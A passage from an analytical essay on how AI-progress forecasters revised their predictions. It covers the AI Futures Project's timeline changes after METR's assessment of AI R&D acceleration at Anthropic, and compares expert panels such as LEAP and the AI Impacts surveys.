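All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. But one person had chosen the parameters for all three. The group acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views, and that Lifland had looked at the simple uplift results before setting his own parameters. The three estimates are therefore much weaker evidence than three independent ones would be.

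The forecasters adjusted the model's output. Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by 2035. He thought this was overconfident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

The August revision also changed the question. From then on, the forecasts assumed that development would go as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown by governments or companies. The group admitted that it had been unclear about this before, since its documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns but some of its members had assumed there would be none. Some of the shift between April and August may come from the new assumption, and nobody outside the group can tell how much, so the August forecasts should start a new stream.

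An unconditional forecast has to account for the chance of a slowdown. If a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance by a certain date assuming no slowdown, and thinks there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that would delay it past that date, their unconditional forecast is 0.75 × 60% = 45%.

### METR's estimate and the November revision

METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data. They published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Their main published evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch capability index, which combines many benchmarks and, in this case, includes unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results:

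| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to March 2024–October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Anthropic's models, alternative analyses | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2x, and 1.3x or 3x would be no surprise |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

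Five days later, Lifland and colleagues announced that everyone in the group now thought an SAR would probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Both forecasts concern the same milestone and condition, so his median had moved about a year or more in three months. The group published quickly because it considered the subject urgent, and warned that its modelling might contain errors.

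It calculated that METR's figures implied a 1.7x speed-up caused by AI, or about 1x plus 80% of the increase from 1x to 1.9x. Three months earlier, its model had produced a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings.

The group then estimated the arrival of an SAR in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match a 1.7x speed-up | February 2027 |
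| Straight-line growth in *research taste*, the skill of choosing promising research | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The February date is the least useful of these as a forecast. Keeping only the simulations that match 1.7x shows what the model implies if METR's estimate is right, but leaves out the chance that the estimate is wrong. The dates moved later when the group required the simulations to also match a 1.2x speed-up in May 2026. Most of the methods use data from Anthropic, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

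### The argument for a large revision

The best reason to revise a lot is that METR looked at evidence outsiders can't normally see. The results for Anthropic's unreleased models make it much harder to argue that the company's progress jumped once, with its Mythos model, and then continued at the old rate. Mowshowitz notes that one could argue this if only the public models were considered.

Anthropic's own estimates were also close to METR's. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, according to its *Review of the "Risks from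 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress is more dramatic than it sounds. Her reasoning has four steps:

1. Capabilities improve through better algorithms and through more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate. She uses 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.
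2. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labour. If the two are equally important, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more labour. After several months, the necessary increase may be about 10 times.
4. Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models make them about 12 times as productive, which is close to that figure.

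If researchers already get ten times as much done, AI must be doing a large part of the work and may soon do the rest. Cotra called the METR report the most important update about AI risk in the past couple of years. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted evidence.

Her calculation also magnifies errors in METR's estimate. If overall progress is only 1.3 times as fast as normal and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress 1.24 times as fast. If algorithms account for 60% of normal progress, they must be improving 1.4 times as fast, and squaring that gives about a doubling of labour. METR's plausible range therefore includes both a useful assistant and something close to an automated laboratory.

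### The argument for doubting the measurement

The estimate falls from 1.9x to 1.4x when METR includes other developers' models. METR suggests two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later speed-up. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case Anthropic's scores may be more trustworthy. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

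The index measures well-specified tasks, and many of its benchmarks are nearly saturated. METR is uncertain how far the results apply to other work, and wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The 80% figure is even less certain, because METR thought that non-AI causes had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, suggests that companies may be scaling up new training methods from a very low level, which would make progress unusually fast until those methods become expensive. Popst also points out that Epoch's index nearly doubled its pace in 2024, well before AI was much help to researchers. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so it already includes most of that earlier speed-up. Still, the example shows that progress can speed up that much for reasons other than AI doing the research.

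METR's public data don't clearly show a further doubling either. Ten days after the group's revision, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time for public models of about 3.6 months, close to the 4 months Kokotajlo had assumed in April. A fitted trend is slow to reflect a recent change, and Anthropic's strongest models aren't public, so the estimate is only weak evidence against a speed-up.

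### A simple Bayesian comparison

Suppose Anthropic's progress is either 1.9 times as fast as before, with 1.7x due to AI, or 1.25 times as fast, with 1.2x due to AI. The second possibility is close to what *My picture of the present in AI* estimated earlier in 2026. That article put the speed-up in engineering at 1.6x but the overall speed-up at only 1.15x or 1.2x, because engineering is just one part of research and research is just one source of progress.

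METR's estimate matches the first possibility. The formula used earlier to compare two time-horizon trends, e^(d² ÷ 2s²), gives the strength of this evidence. Here d is the difference between the natural logarithms of 1.9 and 1.25, which is 0.42, and s is the noise on the same scale. The last two columns show the updated probability of the first possibility for people who initially gave it 4% or 10%.

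| Treatment of the noise | Odds multiplied by | From 4% | From 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 95% interval for Anthropic's index, 1.5x to 2.8x | 32 | 57% | 78% |
| METR's 1.3x to 3x as a 95% interval | 6.9 | 22% | 43% |
| METR's 1.3x to 3x as an 80% interval | 2.3 | 9% | 20% |

METR said only that it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3x or 3x, so either of the last two rows could be a fair reading. Its staff had seen the redacted evidence when they gave that range, so a reader who uses the range and then adds extra weight for that evidence would be counting it twice.

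The 10% column allows for error in the AI Futures Model, as Lifland and Halstead already did when they adjusted its output. Starting above 4% was also reasonable by November because, as Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x about six weeks earlier.

Most of these readings justify a large revision, but the big speed-up is more likely than not only in the first row. That row accounts only for the statistical error in one index, not for METR's doubts about how to analyse it.

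Suppose someone gives an SAR in 2027 a 60% chance if the big speed-up is real and a 15% chance if it isn't. If they think the speed-up is 43% likely to be real, their forecast is 0.43 × 60% + 0.57 × 15% = 34%. If they think it is 78% likely, their forecast is 50%. "Likely in 2027" is therefore at the upper end of what METR's report alone supports, although the group said it also relied on other evidence.

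### Outside reactions

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the revision was in the right direction but went too far. He put the chance of an SAR in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and worried that some people now treated superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He also thought much of the revision should have come earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid progress for months. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, was among those surprised, having expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026.

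Both of Mowshowitz's complaints can be correct. In the experiments described earlier, people gave too little weight to evidence that built up across several signals and too much to some single results. Still, forecasters had good reason to discount what the companies said, because the companies benefit from appearing to be ahead and METR had criticised Anthropic's survey only six months before. It was reasonable to revise more after outsiders had looked at the data, but less reasonable to have given the companies' statements no weight at all until then.

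In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates two conclusions that people drew from the assessment. He revised strongly towards AI soon automating AI research, but only moderately towards an *intelligence explosion*, in which automated research accelerates progress until it produces superintelligence. For that to happen, more capable AI has to do more research labour, this labour has to increase the total research effort, and that effort has to produce more capable AI.

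Davidson thinks METR's findings mainly strengthen the first link. A doubling of progress without a matching increase in compute rules out the view that limited compute for experiments blocks any large speed-up. Limited compute could still become a problem later, and some algorithms might work only at larger scales. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year, which is some evidence against both possibilities.

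The group's forecast of a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 depends on both an early SAR and fast progress after it. By Davidson's reasoning, this forecast should have moved less than the SAR forecast.

Lifland and colleagues asked for corrections and looked for reasons their model had failed, including wrong parameters and missing features, but reached no firm conclusion. They changed the date before they knew what was wrong with the model. Waiting for a full explanation would have meant publishing a forecast they no longer believed, but the next version of the model could change the date again without any new evidence about AI.

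### Greenblatt after GPT-5 and Cotra after Opus 4.6

Greenblatt revised in the opposite direction in August 2025. He had thought there were fairly good arguments that progress would be very fast that year, as companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning and got very large training runs to work. On that fast path, the best models might already have had an 8-hour time horizon. GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes, which is 1.8 doublings shorter, or eight months of progress at the 2025 pace. Greenblatt concluded that AGI before 2029 was substantially less likely than he had thought.

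He explained in a comment on the Redwood Research blog that GPT-5's release was his occasion for writing up what he had learned during the year, not the main basis for this revision. He had earlier worried that he was relying on old beliefs and had planned to reassess them once GPT-5 was out. Planning a review like this helps a forecaster weigh several months of evidence together and avoid overreacting to a single release.

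The revision was also coherent, because anyone who gives some probability to a sudden jump in capabilities has to lower it when the jump does not happen. How much Greenblatt should have lowered it depends on how likely he had thought the jump was.

Later evidence pointed the other way. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reported that AI's 50% time horizon on big software projects that are easy and cheap to check was about 20 times as long as on METR's suite. Its author had expected about 4 times, called that expectation a key mistake, and revised the forecast towards faster progress. The post estimated that time horizons on typical internal tasks at AI companies were a half to a third as long as on METR's suite, a much smaller gap than the 33-fold one Naam inferred for OpenAI.

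Opus 4.6 surprised Cotra within weeks of her January 2026 forecast by achieving much of the growth in time horizons that she had expected for the whole year. As the last section explained, she had reason to raise her forecast even if the trend hadn't sped up.

Although Greenblatt and Cotra revised in opposite directions, both had earlier made forecasts fairly close to the long-run trend. That trend was a sensible starting point, but if the pace did change, they should have given more weight to the chance that the faster trend would continue.

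The problem showed up much sooner in Cotra's forecast because she was predicting a number that METR would measure within months. Greenblatt's forecast about AGI before 2029 could have been just as wrong without anyone noticing for years.

### How to judge the reversals

The AI Futures Project moved its dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, and in the heading of its April post it reminded readers that it had promised to update "in both directions". A reversal alone isn't evidence of overreaction. Suppose Kokotajlo's probability of an SAR before 2028 went from 30% to 60% in November. That jump is unremarkable, because its square is 0.09, and the squared changes in a coherent series of forecasts that starts at 30% should add up to 0.21 on average.

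The group moved its dates earlier three times in a row in 2026, which could mean that it reacted too slowly in April and August. That would fit Mowshowitz's criticism, but three moves are far too few to establish a pattern, and the August change of condition makes one of them hard to interpret. Greenblatt, Cotra and the group followed much of the same METR data, so their similar experiences aren't independent evidence that forecasters in general underreact.

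The group's clearest problems were in how it used particular evidence. In April it treated a change of task suite and a new model as partly separate reasons for the same parameter change, and Kokotajlo used Opus 4.6 again to lower the requirement. In November it changed its forecast substantially because of an estimate whose plausible range included values that would hardly have been surprising. If the overall figure had been 1.3x, AI's contribution would have been 1.24x, which was within the range Greenblatt already expected.

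Nobody can yet say whether the November forecast was too confident. The longer timelines of late 2025 will look mistaken if an SAR arrives in 2027. They may look sensible if it doesn't, although a single missed date wouldn't prove that a forecast of 55% or 60% was unreasonable. The milestone is also hard to observe, because it depends on what a company would prefer to do with its researchers rather than on what it does.

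The forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, so it could not be tested directly if one happened. The group is urging AI companies and governments to slow down or pause. If they do, the best remaining test will be how fast capabilities were improving beforehand. Some evidence on that should come well before the end of 2027. If Anthropic's pace has really doubled and the gains reach its public models, METR's time horizons for those models should start doubling about every two months, and a change that large would become clear in less than six months.

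## Revisions and misses in expert panels and surveys on AI

Cotra, Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project each chose when to revise their forecasts. In a panel, hundreds of people answer the same question on a set date, which makes it easier to distinguish a general shift in opinion from one person's change of mind. It is fairly clear that many first forecasts of AI progress in 2025 and 2026 were too low. But in AI panels the same people have seldom answered the same question twice, so it is much harder to tell whether they revised their forecasts well.

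### Who the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project that began in June 2025 and surveys its panel roughly every month. The institute recruited over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Its white paper on the first three waves, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), counts 339 experts. Not everyone answers every survey. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks.

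Each wave has its own subject, such as science and medicine, AI research, robotics or catastrophic risk, so the panel covers many subjects, but nearly all of its forecast streams contain a single entry. Someone who answered all of the first ten waves made dozens of forecasts and revised hardly any.

The wording of some questions will also complicate comparisons between waves. The Forecasting Research Institute described three scenarios of AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would eventually pick each one as the best match. It then reported the average answer for the "rapid" scenario, 23%, as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A critic objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025) that these are different quantities. Someone certain that 23% of panelists would pick "rapid" would answer 23%, despite also being certain that most of the panel would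 not pick it. The institute corrected its wording, and commenters on its *Introducing LEAP* thanked it. If the average answer rises to 35% in a later wave, panelists may expect faster progress, or they may only expect more disagreement about how fast it was.

### One question asked twice

Wave 8, in April and May 2026, was the first to repeat a question. The question was about AI's impact on society by 2040, measured on forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 (the century), agriculture at level 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10 (the epoch). Panelists assigned probabilities to the levels, and the Forecasting Research Institute calculated each person's expected level. Its comparison covers 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, nine months apart, as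 well as members of the public.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A rise of 0.20 is equivalent to moving 20 percentage points of probability up by one level. The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts and finished roughly where the experts had started. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%.

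The institute also reports that 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first forecast. One point is a large change on this scale, equal to the difference between electricity and agriculture. A participant could move 90% of their probability up a whole level and still be within one point. Another 15% of participants moved up by more than a point, and 11% moved down by more than a point. So individual forecasts changed a great deal, but the average changed little because most of the changes cancelled out.

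If the changes roughly follow a bell curve, those shares imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels, several times the average change. Much of this movement is probably noise, since it is hard to think of news from those nine months that would make one person in nine so much less impressed by AI. People who don't remember last summer's answer have to come up with a new one, and it won't be the same. Averaging over 264 people reduces the uncertainty from this noise to about 0.06 levels, so the rise in the average is probably real.

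### Steady or too slow?

How far the average should have risen depends on how much the year's news should matter for 2040. Suppose a panelist expects level 9 if METR's time horizons keep doubling every four months, and level 7.4 if they double every seven. If the panelist's expected level is 7.86, they give the faster trend a 29% chance. With the measurement noise assumed earlier, nine months of growth exactly on the faster trend multiplies the odds of that trend by 2.6. Its probability rises from 29% to 51%, and the panelist's expected level rises by 0.36.

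The superforecasters moved about that far and the experts about half as far. The size of the revision alone doesn't show whether the experts underreacted, because the right size depends on the two levels in the example, which are invented. If the faster trend would make only half as much difference to AI's impact by 2040 as the example assumes, the right rise is 0.18 and the experts were almost exactly right.

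More survey rounds would help show whether a panel revised its forecasts too slowly. If the average rises in each round by more than the news since the last one can explain, the panel was probably too slow at the start. This test would have to use group averages, because noise in individual answers looks like overreaction. Even then, a few rises in a row would be weak evidence, since all the panelists follow the same news. An average can also lag when the individual panelists don't, as with the economic forecasters who each saw only part of the news.

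A better test compares people with their own earlier statements. Tetlock did this when he compared how much surprised experts changed their beliefs with how much their earlier odds implied they should. Wave 9 has the forecasts needed for such a test. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 5% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 if progress by 2030 is rapid, and 1% if it is slow. A panelist with those views who later moves 20 percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress should raise their overall forecast of catastrophe by 0.2 × (5 − 1) = 0.8 points. If they don't raise it at all, they have either underreacted or changed their mind about how dangerous rapid progress would be, and the institute could ask them which.

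That test requires asking the same questions a second time. The institute reported no repeated questions in wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, or in wave 10, which ended on 7 July and covered health, wealth and life satisfaction (Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*).

One wave 9 question is especially worth repeating. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. This didn't count because the models had already been released, but it is evidence about what governments are willing to do. Repeating the question would show how much weight panelists give to an event that nearly resolves it.

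### Short-run forecasts that were too low

The panel's forecasts of benchmark scores soon proved wrong. In wave 4, which closed on 20 December 2025, panelists predicted the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, reports several other misses.

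| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | 33% by the end of 2030 (median expert) | 33% shortly after December 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (median expert) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
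| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The LiveCodeBench miss is less dramatic than it looks. According to a note below the institute's post, the hard set had only 15 problems. The leading models had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five, so the progress experts expected to take until 2030 amounted to four more problems. Todd puts the score at 53% at the end of 2025, which suggests the result also depends a lot on which problems are counted.

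The time-horizon forecast is more informative because readers can see where it came from. Doubling every seven months would bring April's record of 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of December, which is exactly the experts' median. Doubling every four months would bring it to 6.4 hours, close to Todd's forecast of 6. The experts' median therefore matched METR's old long-run trend, although METR had published a much shorter doubling time for recent models three months earlier.

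The experts' next answer implied an even slower pace. They gave a 50% chance that a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. If the horizon doubled every seven months, a record of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 would reach eight hours by the autumn of 2027. The two medians may come from different experts, but together they suggest that many expected progress to slow sharply after 2026. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028, much closer to what their own short-run forecast implied.

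*AI 2027*, a deliberately aggressive scenario, put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure for that month at about $65 billion.

Another forecast, about ForecastBench, is harder to judge. This test compares AI systems' forecasting accuracy with a score that superforecasters achieved in 2024. In wave 5, superforecasters expected AI to beat that score by 2028, experts by 2030 and the public by 2033. By July 2026 several systems had probably matched it, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Because the forecasts were about beating the score rather than matching it, the superforecasters' date could still prove about right.

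Forecasters could have predicted an early AI win on ForecastBench while thinking that it would mean little. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that many superforecasters expected an early win because the test has a lot of questions about weather, sport and share prices, where AI has better access to data. Others noted that the organisers test several systems every two weeks, so one would eventually pass by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in this argument.

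### The Millennium Prize Problems

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The median expert gave a 20% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*.

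Todd counts one of the seven as solved by AI in September 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

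The 60% forecast would get a Brier score of 0.32, better than a coin toss, and the 20% forecast would get 1.28. Neither score reflects how early the event came. If the experts' 20% is spread evenly over the years to 2030, they gave it about a 5% chance by late November 2026. AI researchers were about as doubtful in December 2024. Their median date for AI solving such a problem was around 2054, which implies about a 4% chance by November 2026 if the yearly chance is constant. Todd gave 7% by December 2027, slightly less than the 9% that the LEAP median implies.

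A median forecast of 2054 leaves some chance of an earlier date, so an event that happens 28 years before then doesn't by itself show that the forecast was wrong. Events with a 4% or 5% chance do occur. But bad luck is a poor explanation here, because the same groups also underestimated AI on mathematics and programming benchmarks. Todd's explanation is that he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

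### Todd's account of his own errors

Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in October 2026 and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little. In his ranking, superforecasters and the public missed by the most, AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that reading the leaders' six-month predictions as six to 18 months would have worked well. But an event that takes 18 months instead of six takes three times as long as predicted, so "slightly" understates the error at that end of the range.

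Todd explains why his forecasts were too low. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last or progress would return to its older pace, so he often forecast a value halfway between the two. The faster trend continued, and he thinks he also gave too little weight to the chance of a further speed-up.

Someone who finds the two trends equally likely can sensibly put their median between them, but their range should include both. Todd made five formal forecasts for LEAP. The outcomes of three are within his stated ranges or on course to be, but the results for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were far above his ranges. The ranges are a better guide to his mistake than the medians, and on those two questions they were too narrow.

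### Which questions count, and how many there really are

Todd's general conclusion is probably right about benchmarks, but his method exaggerates it. In October, he scored several forecasts for the end of 2026. The best score on a benchmark can only rise, so a forecast that is too low can be proved wrong months before its deadline, while one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline. Scoring such forecasts early therefore reveals the underestimates first. Todd does say his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies may prove too high.

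The verdict also depends on which subjects the questions cover. AI companies can train and check their models most easily in mathematics and programming. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, and he says they were right, so a list with more questions about the economy would have produced a milder verdict.

Other forecasters did well on FrontierMath, one of the benchmarks that Todd missed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews an AI Digest survey whose median respondent expected AI to score 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. The median forecast was also about right for RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, but 20 points too low for Cybench, a cybersecurity test. For OSWorld, which tests computer use, the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%.

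Respondents to the AI Digest survey expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, while Todd, "more bullish than most" of the LEAP panel, expected 32% by the end of 2026. The AI Digest respondents may have known the benchmark better, or the two surveys may have counted scores differently. Either way, a forecaster could have come close with what people knew in 2025.

The misses are also correlated. Suppose a forecaster thinks the old and new trends are equally likely and answers halfway between them on ten questions. If the new trend continues, all ten answers will be too low, and if the old one returns, all ten will be too high. The probability that all ten are too low is therefore one in two, whereas it would be about 1 in 1,000 if the questions were independent. If the errors in Todd's five formal forecasts have a correlation of 0.6, the formula used earlier for benchmarks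 with shared faults implies that the five carry about as much information as one and a half independent forecasts.

This also weakens Todd's ranking of the groups. In wave 4, the institute found that experts and superforecasters mostly gave similar forecasts, but experts tended to expect more progress when they differed. During a period of fast progress, the group that habitually expects more will score better even if it is no more skilled. In wave 8, the superforecasters were slightly more optimistic on time horizons, so their last place depends partly on which questions Todd scored.

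### Surveys with new respondents each time

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks when unaided machines will outperform humans at every task, and separately when all occupations will be fully automatable. The table gives the years by which the combined forecasts reach 50% probability.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
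|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The first date hardly moved in six years, but this was still a revision because the expected wait fell from 45 years to 37, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). The date then moved 13 years earlier in fourteen months, and the date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. AI Impacts notes that the 2022 and 2023 surveys had mostly identical questions, so the wording explains little of the change.

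The 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys had mostly different respondents. AI Impacts recruited from two conferences in 2022 and six in 2023. Even if everyone from 2022 had answered again, they would have made up only 27% of the 2023 sample. Many researchers probably changed their minds in the fourteen months between the surveys, which included the release of ChatGPT. But the surveys don't track individuals' forecasts, and we can't tell from a shift in the median how many people revised theirs or by how much.

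The dates also depend on how analysts combine the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a curve to each person's three points and then merge the curves. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement. As a small sign of this, AI Impacts first gave the 2022 survey's date as 2059, a year earlier than the later comparison implies.

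The 69-year gap in 2023 between the dates for every task and every occupation is a larger problem, because machines that outperform people at every task could presumably do every job. Changing the wording shifted the answer about five times as far as fourteen eventful months did. People whose first forecast depends so heavily on the wording probably don't have a settled view to revise, so even a careful repeat of the survey would partly measure that instability.

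The next survey took place in December 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarises the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The same survey gave the 2054 date for mathematics, so researchers could bring their general timelines forward and still predict one achievement far too late.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament after three years

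The 2022 tournament was closer to a study of revision, because its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting catastrophic risks and related trends, reading one another's arguments and changing their answers. They stopped on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

In 2025 the organisers scored the questions that had resolved. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. So the tournament gives little reason to prefer experts to superforecasters on short-run questions, or to trust one group's long-run risk forecasts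 more because of its short-run accuracy.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute explains that both rules were favoured because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The result doesn't apply to AI benchmarks, where a forecast of no change would have been badly wrong. In September 2025 the institute reported that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three benchmarks: MATH, MMLU and QuALITY.

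Those errors can't show that anyone was slow to react to ChatGPT, because the participants couldn't revise their forecasts after it appeared. Someone who gave a low forecast in October 2022 and privately doubled it in December would get the same score as someone who never changed it.

### Bad first forecasts and slow revisions

The error in a forecaster's latest forecast depends on how wrong the first one was and how well they revised it. A forecaster who revises well can therefore still miss by a lot if the first forecast was far off, and most of the AI data doesn't show whether a large miss came from a bad start or from poor revision.

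| Source | Who answered again | What an analyst can measure |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP, impact by 2040 | The same 264 people, after nine months | Revisions, but no errors until 2040 |
| LEAP, benchmarks | Nobody, up to wave 10 | Errors in first forecasts |
| AI Impacts surveys | Mostly different people | Movement of the median |
| 2022 tournament | The same people, over four months | Revisions in 2022, and errors in the final forecasts |

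On the time-horizon question, a second round would have shown which panelists revised their forecasts in response to new evidence. METR's 3.1-hour result of 8 May set a minimum for the year-end record, and growth from there would reach 6.7 hours by the end of December even on the old seven-month trend. If the institute had asked again the following week, it could have distinguished between two panelists with the same first forecast of 3.4 hours, one who kept it and clearly failed to revise, and another who promptly corrected a poor forecast by raising it to 7.

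The distinction is less clear when a new question depends on an old belief. Nobody had forecast the year-end time horizon for LEAP before April 2026, so the experts' 3.4 hours was a first forecast. But they had held views about the pace of AI progress for years, and by April they could have seen GPT-5.2 reach, within weeks, the score they had forecast for 2030, FrontierMath scores reach 40%, and METR shorten its estimate of the doubling time. Their median still matched the seven-month doubling trend, which suggests that many of them had been slow to revise those views.

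The wave 4 forecast is weaker evidence of this, because panelists made it before GPT-5.2's result and before the final FrontierMath score for 2025. They first had several clear misses to learn from in April. Todd says he had stopped forecasting halfway between the trends by the end of 2025, and his figure of 6 hours is close to what the faster trend implied. This is one forecaster's account of his own success, but it suggests that a person could have learned from the early misses in time for the April question.

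## Running a set of linked AI risk questions

A panelist who becomes more confident that AI will soon automate coding should usually change their forecast of an AI catastrophe too. Linked questions are sometimes asked in separate surveys, as LEAP did with AGI and catastrophe. An organiser who keeps such questions open for years has to work out how much a change in one forecast should change the others, and when to ask panelists to revisit them.

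### Question clusters and conditional trees

Tetlock has long argued for breaking big questions into small ones. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* explains that he and Peter Scoblic proposed clusters of questions that give early signs of which imagined future is likely to emerge. Muehlhauser (2016) passed on Tetlock's call for such questions about advanced AI in *Tetlock wants suggestions for strong AI signposts*.

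A cluster shows people what to watch, but not how far each answer should move the main forecast. A *conditional tree* adds those numbers in a simple diagram of events, where each link shows how much more or less likely one event makes the next. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested the method on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which earlier events would greatly change their forecast, and turned the answers into 75 questions.

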